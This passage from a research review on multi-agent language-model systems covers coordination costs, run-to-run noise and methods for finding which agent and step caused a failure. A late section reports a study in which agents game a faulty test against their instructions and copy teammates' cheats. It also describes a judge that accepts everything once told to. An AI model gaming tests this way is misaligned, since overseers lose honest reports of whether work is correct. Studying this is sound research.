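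The complete failure is not very surprising, because the uncoordinated agents saw only their own part of the task and nobody checked the combined result. They could have kept to a shared budget only by luck. Ju also notes that dividing the resource in advance can remove the need for coordination. For example, once the workshop's organiser has split the budget, each agent can spend its share without consulting the others. But this is less flexible, because money left over from the room cannot pay for a more expensive flight.

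To estimate the possible saving, Ju classified 65 common business processes and found that 74% needed no coordination to be correct. All 17 of the others involved a limited shared resource. If *f* is the fraction that needs coordination, and coordinating a task multiplies its cost by *c*, coordinating everything wastes

(1 − *f*)(*c* − 1)/*c*

of total spending. With *f* = 0.26 and the measured costs, that comes to 42–57%. This is an upper limit, because few organisations coordinate everything equally, and coordination can improve speed or style even when correctness does not require it.

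Language models weaken the guarantee because the order of their inputs can affect their decisions. A monotonic program's result depends on what it receives, not the order, but shopping agents in Magentic Marketplace strongly favoured whichever proposal came first. Two agents can therefore reach different decisions after reading the same complete log in different orders, and even a single agent may not make the same decision twice.

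### The same system, run again

A system's score can change between runs even when nobody changes the system. In June, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy measured the size of this change in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026). They had planned to compare two ways for customer-service agents to learn from one another's failures, both using a shared record of failed actions. In one version, the agent received a summary of the record at the start of a task. In the other, software warned the agent whenever it repeated a failed action. A third version had no shared record.

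Each version used Claude Haiku 4.5 to attempt the same 100 retail tasks twice. The record was empty on the first attempt, with nothing to summarise or warn about, so all three versions should have performed alike. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy paired the results by task, counted how many tasks only one version solved, and then repeated the whole experiment.

| First attempts compared | Gap in first experiment | Gap in second experiment | Combined |
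|---|---|---|---|
| No record minus warnings | +10 points | 0 | +5 |
| Summary minus no record | +8 | −3 | +2.5 |
| Summary minus warnings | +18 | −3 | +7.5 |

The first row is the cleanest comparison because neither version's coordination code did anything. Its combined gap has a 95% interval from −2 to +12 points. The two versions also differed on more tasks than the net gap shows. In the first experiment, one version solved 21 tasks that the other failed and failed 11 that the other solved, so their outcomes differed on 32 of 100 tasks. In the second, their outcomes differed on 26 tasks, but the differences cancelled out.

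The 18-point gap in the first experiment is the most instructive. It was statistically significant even after correcting for three comparisons, but it vanished in the second experiment. A researcher with only the first experiment could have published it as a finding. In that experiment, all three versions solved 54% of tasks on the second attempt, when the record was no longer empty.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared ten published gains from multi-agent designs with this range. Seven were below 12 points, the upper end of the interval for the cleanest comparison. Another was below 15, roughly the upper end for the largest combined gap, and two were above it. A gain of five or ten points from a single run therefore deserves little confidence until someone repeats it. The eight smaller gains may still be real, because the studies used other models, tasks and measures, and the noise itself varies.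 The gaps nearly disappeared in a small test on airline tasks but reached 20 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Other studies found smaller but still troublesome variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that across 60,000 runs of six single-agent systems, single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even at the setting meant to make a model's output least random. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) reran a medical system without agents that act only after the diagnosis and so cannot change it. Accuracy on 624 patients still moved by up to 2.4 points.

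Larger tests help, but the number of tasks needed rises quickly as the gain to be detected shrinks. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy estimate that detecting a 10-point gain takes about 250 paired tasks and a 5-point gain about 1,000, while their benchmark has 114.

### Which styles are repeatable

The noise-floor study covers only agents with a shared record of failures, so its results can't be used to rank the coordination styles. The evidence for markets is little more than the six-task gap between two runs of MarketBench. Peer-to-peer exchange has some encouraging results on toy problems, such as 49 successes in 50 runs when agents shared a store of arithmetic results. There seem to be no comparable figures for debate and central coordination on realistic tasks.

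Voting among independent agents should, in theory, make results more repeatable. Suppose one agent solves a task 80% of the time. Its consistency is 0.36 on the measure by Rabanser and colleagues, (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate. A majority of five such agents would be right 94% of the time, which raises the score to 0.78. If each agent is right only 20% of the time, the vote also scores 0.78, because the majority is wrong 94% of the time. Debate might make results more repeatable by drawing agents together, or less repeatable if an early mistake sometimes sways the whole group. A central coordinator could make results less repeatable, since a different plan changes everything that follows.

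Settling this would take repeated runs of each style with the same model, tools and tasks. Two or three runs per task are too few, because the consistency score is biased upwards in small samples. A task that agents complete half the time should score 0, but two runs will have the same outcome half the time by chance, so the average score is 0.5. Using *k* runs adds 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*k* to the expected score, where *p* is the task's success rate. With ten runs, the bias is at most 0.1, and researchers can correct for it.

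About 250 tasks with ten runs each would be a reasonable start. Comparing one half of each style's runs with the other half would show how large a gap appears when nothing has changed. Researchers should record what the agents did as well as whether they succeeded, since a team could reliably book a suitable room but be unpredictable about which one it books. Some runs should deliver the same messages in a different order, to separate the randomness of the models from the effects of timing.

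## Fault localisation: whether the agent and step that went wrong can be found

To stop a failure from recurring, a developer has to find its cause, often from the trace of a single run, because a second run may not reproduce the failure.

### Two definitions of the decisive error

A failed run often contains several mistakes, and only some of them affect the outcome. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error by what would happen if someone corrected it. Imagine replacing one agent's action with a correct one, leaving the earlier steps unchanged and letting the later ones adjust. If the run would then have succeeded, the mistake was decisive. Let *Z* be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. The decisive error is agent *i*'s action at the earliest step *t* for which

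*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with that action corrected) = 0.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the decisive step, the earliest one after which failure is inevitable. A mistake is not decisive while another agent responsible for catching it can still do so. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier approves it, the verifier's approval is the decisive step.

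The two definitions can disagree about the workshop. Suppose a central coordinator runs it, and the trace has four steps:

1. The coordinator tells the room agent that the date is "04/06", meaning 4 June.
2. The room agent compares venues.
3. The room agent books a room for 6 April.
4. The coordinator accepts the confirmation without checking the date.

Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the error is the coordinator's message at step 1, because writing "4 June" there would have saved the workshop and no earlier correction was possible. But failure was not yet inevitable, because the room agent could have asked which month the coordinator meant. If the venue allows cancellations, the workshop could still have been saved until the coordinator accepted the booking at step 4. If the venue gives no refunds and there is no money for another room, failure became inevitable at step 3, and the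 room agent is responsible.

Someone rewriting the instructions can sensibly aim to correct the earliest mistake, while the step that made failure inevitable shows where a check was most needed. But "inevitable" is a strict test for language models, since an agent might always notice the problem by luck. A more practical approach would be to replay the run many times from each step and see where the success rate falls. If 90% of replays succeed from the start, 50% after the ambiguous message and 5% after the booking, both steps greatly reduced the chance of success, and naming only one would be misleading.

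### How often automated methods find the error

Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. A program generated 126 of the systems, and the other was Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs specialist agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

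Language models did poorly at the same job. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On Magentic-One, the best method found the right step 8.77% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the agent is a coarser test, because a method can choose the wrong message from the right agent. In the workshop, a method that blamed the coordinator for step 4 instead of step 1 would get the agent right and the step wrong.

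The logs in Who&When also omit each agent's full instructions and the messages it received, though they record what it wrote. For example, if an agent writes "I have booked 6 April", the log doesn't show whether the coordinator had written "6 April" or the ambiguous "04/06". Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of failure from these logs in at least 21% of cases.

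Chen and colleagues therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures with complete traces. The failures come from Magentic-One, from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task, and from SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes software. Investigators can also restart a system partway through a run to test what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. The table shows how well an investigating agent did when it knew the correct answer to the original task.

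| Evidence available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace and replay | 67% | 33% |

Most of the improvement came from the fuller record. When Chen and colleagues removed only the agents' inputs, accuracy at finding the faulty step fell from 30% to 19%. An investigator with the full trace but not the correct answer to the task found the faulty step 26% of the time. The models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, are no longer the strongest, so newer models may do better.

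Later methods examine how mistakes pass between agents. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a question about which US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the agent that read the result reported Honolulu and Quincy, and this error reached the final answer. A diagram of who used whose output would connect these steps but would not show where the error began.

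BLADE looks for that point in three stages:

1. It estimates which earlier steps each step depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs.
2. It selects the most likely handoffs and checks whether the receiving agent used the information correctly, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one.
3. It reads the whole trace again with these findings and chooses the decisive step, which can be one that it did not check.

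On 1,228 failed runs, this method found the step that went wrong 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than reading the whole log at once, depending on the set of failures. The second stage, checking the handoffs, helped most, adding 2.4 to 3.4 points in all four sets where Guo and colleagues tested it. Knowing which steps depended on which gave mixed results by itself.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also traces how errors spread, and reports higher step accuracy than the other methods it compares on both parts of Who&When. But every method was still much better at identifying the agent than the step.

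### Types of failure

Even when nobody can find the exact step, it helps to know what kind of failure occurred. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed a taxonomy called MAST by reading 150 traces, then used a language model to label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. It has 14 types of failure in three categories:

| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
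|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%); not knowing when to stop (12.4%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%) |
| Checking the work | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%); checking too little or not at all (8.2%) |

Three human experts agreed closely on the labels after several rounds of discussion, but the labels describe what went wrong and do not establish who was responsible. In one trace, an agent managing a phone app learned that the username had to be a phone number but did not tell its supervisor. The supervisor kept supplying an email address and never asked why the login failed. Cemri and colleagues label this as withholding information, though the supervisor could also have saved the task by asking. The workshop failure would get at least two labels, because the room agent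 did not ask for clarification and the coordinator did not check the date.

MAST also fits some coordination styles better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which presents a taxonomy for agents with separate principals and private information, notes that MAST comes from systems with a shared orchestrator and workspace. Some of MAST's failure types, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own context. Other failures have no equivalent in MAST, such as agents never discovering that another agent has a useful skill.

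In three case studies from their forecasting experiment, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov found a different failure in each design. Agents that criticised one another abandoned a correct minority view, a pipeline passed on weak evidence with too much confidence, and a consensus group settled near the midpoint of its members' forecasts. They think a design's typical failures may be predictable from its specification, but three questions are too few to establish that.

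### Planting faults on purpose

Researchers can also plant a fault and see what happens, which gives them a known cause to compare with a diagnosis. Some communication faults are too rare or dangerous to wait for in a working system, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, planted 15 types of fault by changing agents' prompts, rewriting their outputs or redirecting their messages. For each fault, they measured

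robustness = tasks still solved with the fault / tasks solved without it.

The tests covered three systems. MetaGPT is a software pipeline whose agents work in sequence and share a pool of messages. Camel pairs an agent that gives instructions with one that carries them out. In Table-Critic, a judge checks answers and sends faulty ones back for revision. The ranges below cover two models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.

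| Planted fault | MetaGPT | Camel | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan that agents cannot carry out | 44–56% | not tested | over 89% |
| An agent with conflicting roles | 24–32% | 61–70% | 79–91% |
| An agent told to trust another without checking | 0% | 0% | 6–71% |

A loop that returns bad work for revision seems to contain many faults that would ruin a pipeline. But the systems worked on different kinds of task, so their designs may not explain the whole difference. The loop also depends on its judge. When Jia and colleagues instructed Table-Critic's judge to accept everything, GPT-5 followed the instruction and the system kept only 6% of its successes. With DeepSeek-V3, which often didn't follow it, the system kept 71%.

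The mistake in the workshop resembles another of their faults, in which a clear instruction becomes vague. For example, "Sort by revenue descending" became "Organize the data appropriately". When instructions were vague or contradictory, MetaGPT kept less than 14% of its successes and Table-Critic kept 17–41%. Agents cannot reliably recover information that nobody gave them, so they do better to ask the user, but some of the systems had no way to do this.

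These experiments measure whether a system survives a fault, not whether an investigator can find it. A filter that discards extreme proposals can protect a group from a faulty agent without identifying that agent. Figures for error amplification also do not measure how easy an error is to trace.

### What evidence each style leaves

| Style | Usual record | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Every answer and revision, in order | Why an agent changed its mind |
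| Market | Bids, awards, contracts and payments | How a bidder estimated its chances and did the work |
| Peer-to-peer exchange | Each agent's log, and perhaps a shared one | A single order of events, and what each agent had read before acting |
| Central coordination | Assignments and reports in one place | What workers did between reports |

A debate transcript shows when an agent changed its answer from 4 June to 6 April. It is a less reliable record of why, since an agent may write that an argument persuaded it when it was only deferring to the majority. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the probabilities a model assigns to its own words can reveal bad reasoning. In debates about how to score essays, one agent argued for a score and an auditor criticised the argument. Given two arguments, only one of them seriously flawed, these probabilities would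 identify the flawed one about 80% of the time if the first agent wrote them, but only 63% of the time if the auditor did. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A critic's mistakes may therefore be harder to detect than the mistakes it is supposed to catch.

The record of events is hardest to reconstruct in peer-to-peer exchange. Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, so that all events form one sequence, but peers can act at the same time. When the travel and catering agents each spend the same last 500 euros, cancelling either purchase would keep the workshop within budget. Neither agent made the earlier mistake, and each acted correctly on what it had read, but the rule for sharing the budget failed.

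A shared log like DeLM's helps, but to explain a clash, investigators also need a record of which entries each agent had read when it acted.

### Leaving one debater out

In a debate, investigators can measure an agent's influence by running the debate again without it. This is called leave-one-out attribution:

influence of agent *i* = accuracy of the full debate − accuracy without agent *i*.

A positive result means that the agent helped. The method is expensive because every agent needs its own rerun. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*, put the cost of one rerun at

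(*N* − 1)[*Q* + *R*(*N* − 2)(*T* − 1) + *RT*] tokens,

where *N* is the number of agents in the full debate, *T* the number of rounds, *Q* the length of the question prompt and *R* the length of a reply. Their cheaper version keeps the original debate and adds one round, in which the other agents answer again after an instruction to disregard agent *i*. If that instruction takes *C* tokens, the cost is

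(*N* − 1)(*C* + *R*).

With five agents, three rounds, a 200-token question, 300-token replies and a 50-token instruction, each rerun uses 11,600 tokens, so testing all five agents requires 58,000. The extra rounds use 1,400 tokens each, or 7,000 in total. These totals exclude the tokens for rereading the original debate, which would reduce the saving for users who pay for them.

The approximation is only moderately reliable. Cui and colleagues tested it in debates between two GPT-3.5 agents and one weaker agent. Leaving out the weak agent raised accuracy on grade-school maths from 76.1% to 81.5%, and the approximation gave 81.1%. Leaving out a strong agent instead barely changed accuracy, at 75.7%, but the approximation again gave 81.1%, which wrongly made the strong agent look harmful. One possible reason is that the remaining agents' answers already reflect the arguments they are told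 to ignore. The models are also old, and newer ones may follow that instruction better.

Even a full rerun can miss a shared mistake. Suppose four of five debaters read "04/06" as 6 April. Leaving out any one of the four still gives a three-to-one majority for the wrong date, so none of them appears to have caused the error.

### Who pays and who caused the failure

A market's contracts can settle who pays for a failure without anyone finding its cause. Suppose the workshop contract says 4 June, but the venue's agent relies on an earlier message from the organiser's agent that says "04/06" and reserves the room for 6 April. The venue has broken the contract and owes the organiser a refund. But the mistake would not have happened if the organiser's agent had written "4 June", and that agent needs correcting because the next venue could misread the same wording.

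The same applies when an overconfident bidder wins a task and fails. The bidder is penalised, but the fix may be to change how the auction scores bids. Chen and colleagues' definition of the decisive step is also partly about liability, because it depends on which agent had the duty to check. Developers who use it should write down those duties before anything goes wrong.

When agents belong to different companies, it may be hard to find what caused a failure, even with a clear contract. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, argue that Agent2Agent makes debugging and assigning liability harder by letting agents keep information private, and that companies will need fuller audit records than the protocol guarantees. An organiser who receives only the venue agent's messages is in much the same position as the TraceElephant investigators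 who saw only outputs and found the right step about half as often as those who saw full traces. Contracts could require each company to keep complete logs and disclose the relevant parts after a failure.

### Whether a hierarchy is easier to audit

Supporters of central coordination argue that failures are easier to trace when one agent assigns the work and receives the results. The evidence is at least easier to collect, since the coordinator's log contains every assignment and report.

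The evidence that this makes the decisive step easier to find is much weaker. With full traces, the investigating agent found the right step in 30.8% of failures in Magentic-One, which has a fixed orchestrator, 30.6% in CaptainAgent, which forms a new team each time, and 29.6% in the single-agent SWE-Agent. The fixed hierarchy gave no visible advantage. However, CaptainAgent also has a central controller, so the comparison is between kinds of central control and includes no debate, market or group of equals.

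The investigator was also worse at finding errors that occurred early in Magentic-One's failures. Chen and colleagues divided the failures into thirds by when the decisive step occurred. The investigator found that step in 8% of the failures in the earliest third, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the latest. Magentic-One's failures tended to start early, when the orchestrator was planning and assigning the work. If the orchestrator divides the task badly, there may be no visible problem until several workers have acted on its plan, and the trace then contains many later errors that look like the cause.

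A hierarchy may tolerate mistakes better than other structures. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) found that faulty agents lowered performance by 5.5% in a hierarchical structure, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. This supports having a supervisor, but it does not show that anyone could find the faulty agent afterwards. Developers could make a hierarchy easier to audit by having the coordinator record the reasons for its plan and the exact evidence it used to accept each result.

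### When agents copy one another's cheating

The methods so far assume that a failure starts with one agent and spreads to others that use its work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies a harder case, in which agents see a teammate break a rule and then break it themselves. The November 2026 report covers 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents.

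The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. The instructions told agents not to write code to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then placed them in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

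Cheats still influenced other agents after being rejected. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round, and no code had an acceptance label. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

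A search for one culprit fails here because one accepted cheat in the record had almost the same effect as three. Among agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% cheated when the record contained no accepted cheats, 96% when it contained one, and all of them when it contained three. Together, the three cheats raised the rate by 56 points, but removing any one of them would probably lower it by four points at most. Leave-one-out attribution would therefore find almost no influence for any of the three cheaters.

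Blaming the earliest cheater does not work well, because others might have cheated anyway. In the first round of the team experiment, when the shared record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Some agents also cheated after seeing honest teammates fail the test. The agents that copied a cheat wrote their own code, so a search for copied text could miss the connection. Each of them can be held responsible for breaking the rule, but the failure began with a faulty test and a system that rewarded passing it.

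The remedies therefore concern the whole group. Vaid recommends warning agents before a cheat is accepted, and accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12%, compared with 30% without them. Warnings worked less well after a cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

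Most of the experiments used one model, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so imitation may depend heavily on the model. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, but in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

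### What a direct test would need

No benchmark seems to compare how easily investigators can find faults under all four styles. The test of BLADE comes closest, since its failed runs include an orchestrated system, a debate system and a pipeline, but it was designed to compare diagnostic methods and includes no market and no peers that divide up the work themselves. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) notes that existing methods mostly rely on traces and do not use the communication topology as an input, although knowing which agents could message which others would rule out some explanations.

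Larger sets of failures now exist. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs from 15 frameworks. Its designers planted an error in each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know at least one cause of each failure. But *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer. *Aegis* provides another 9,533 runs from a range of designs, with labelled faults.

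A fair comparison would give all four styles the same models, tools and tasks, and plant the same faults in each. The faults should include an ambiguous date, a false result, an overconfident estimate, an out-of-date budget and a cheat that other agents can copy. Investigators would diagnose each failure twice, once with the complete trace and once with only the records a single principal would hold. They should be able to name several agents, or a faulty rule, when no single step explains the failure.

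The scoring has to allow for differences in trace length. In one setting of the simulated factory, bidding took about four times as many messages as centralised control, so a random guess at the faulty message would be right only a quarter as often. Researchers should also count the faults that each style repairs, because a style that repairs its easy faults leaves only difficult ones to diagnose and could therefore look harder to audit.

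The strongest check on a diagnosis is to correct the suspected step, rerun the system several times, and compare the results with uncorrected reruns. Some of the software for this exists. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records matching traces with and without a planted fault, but users still have to compare them by hand. The test would also have to be larger than TraceElephant. Researchers would need about 350 failed runs of each coordination style to distinguish one in which investigators find 30% of faulty steps from one in which they find 40%.
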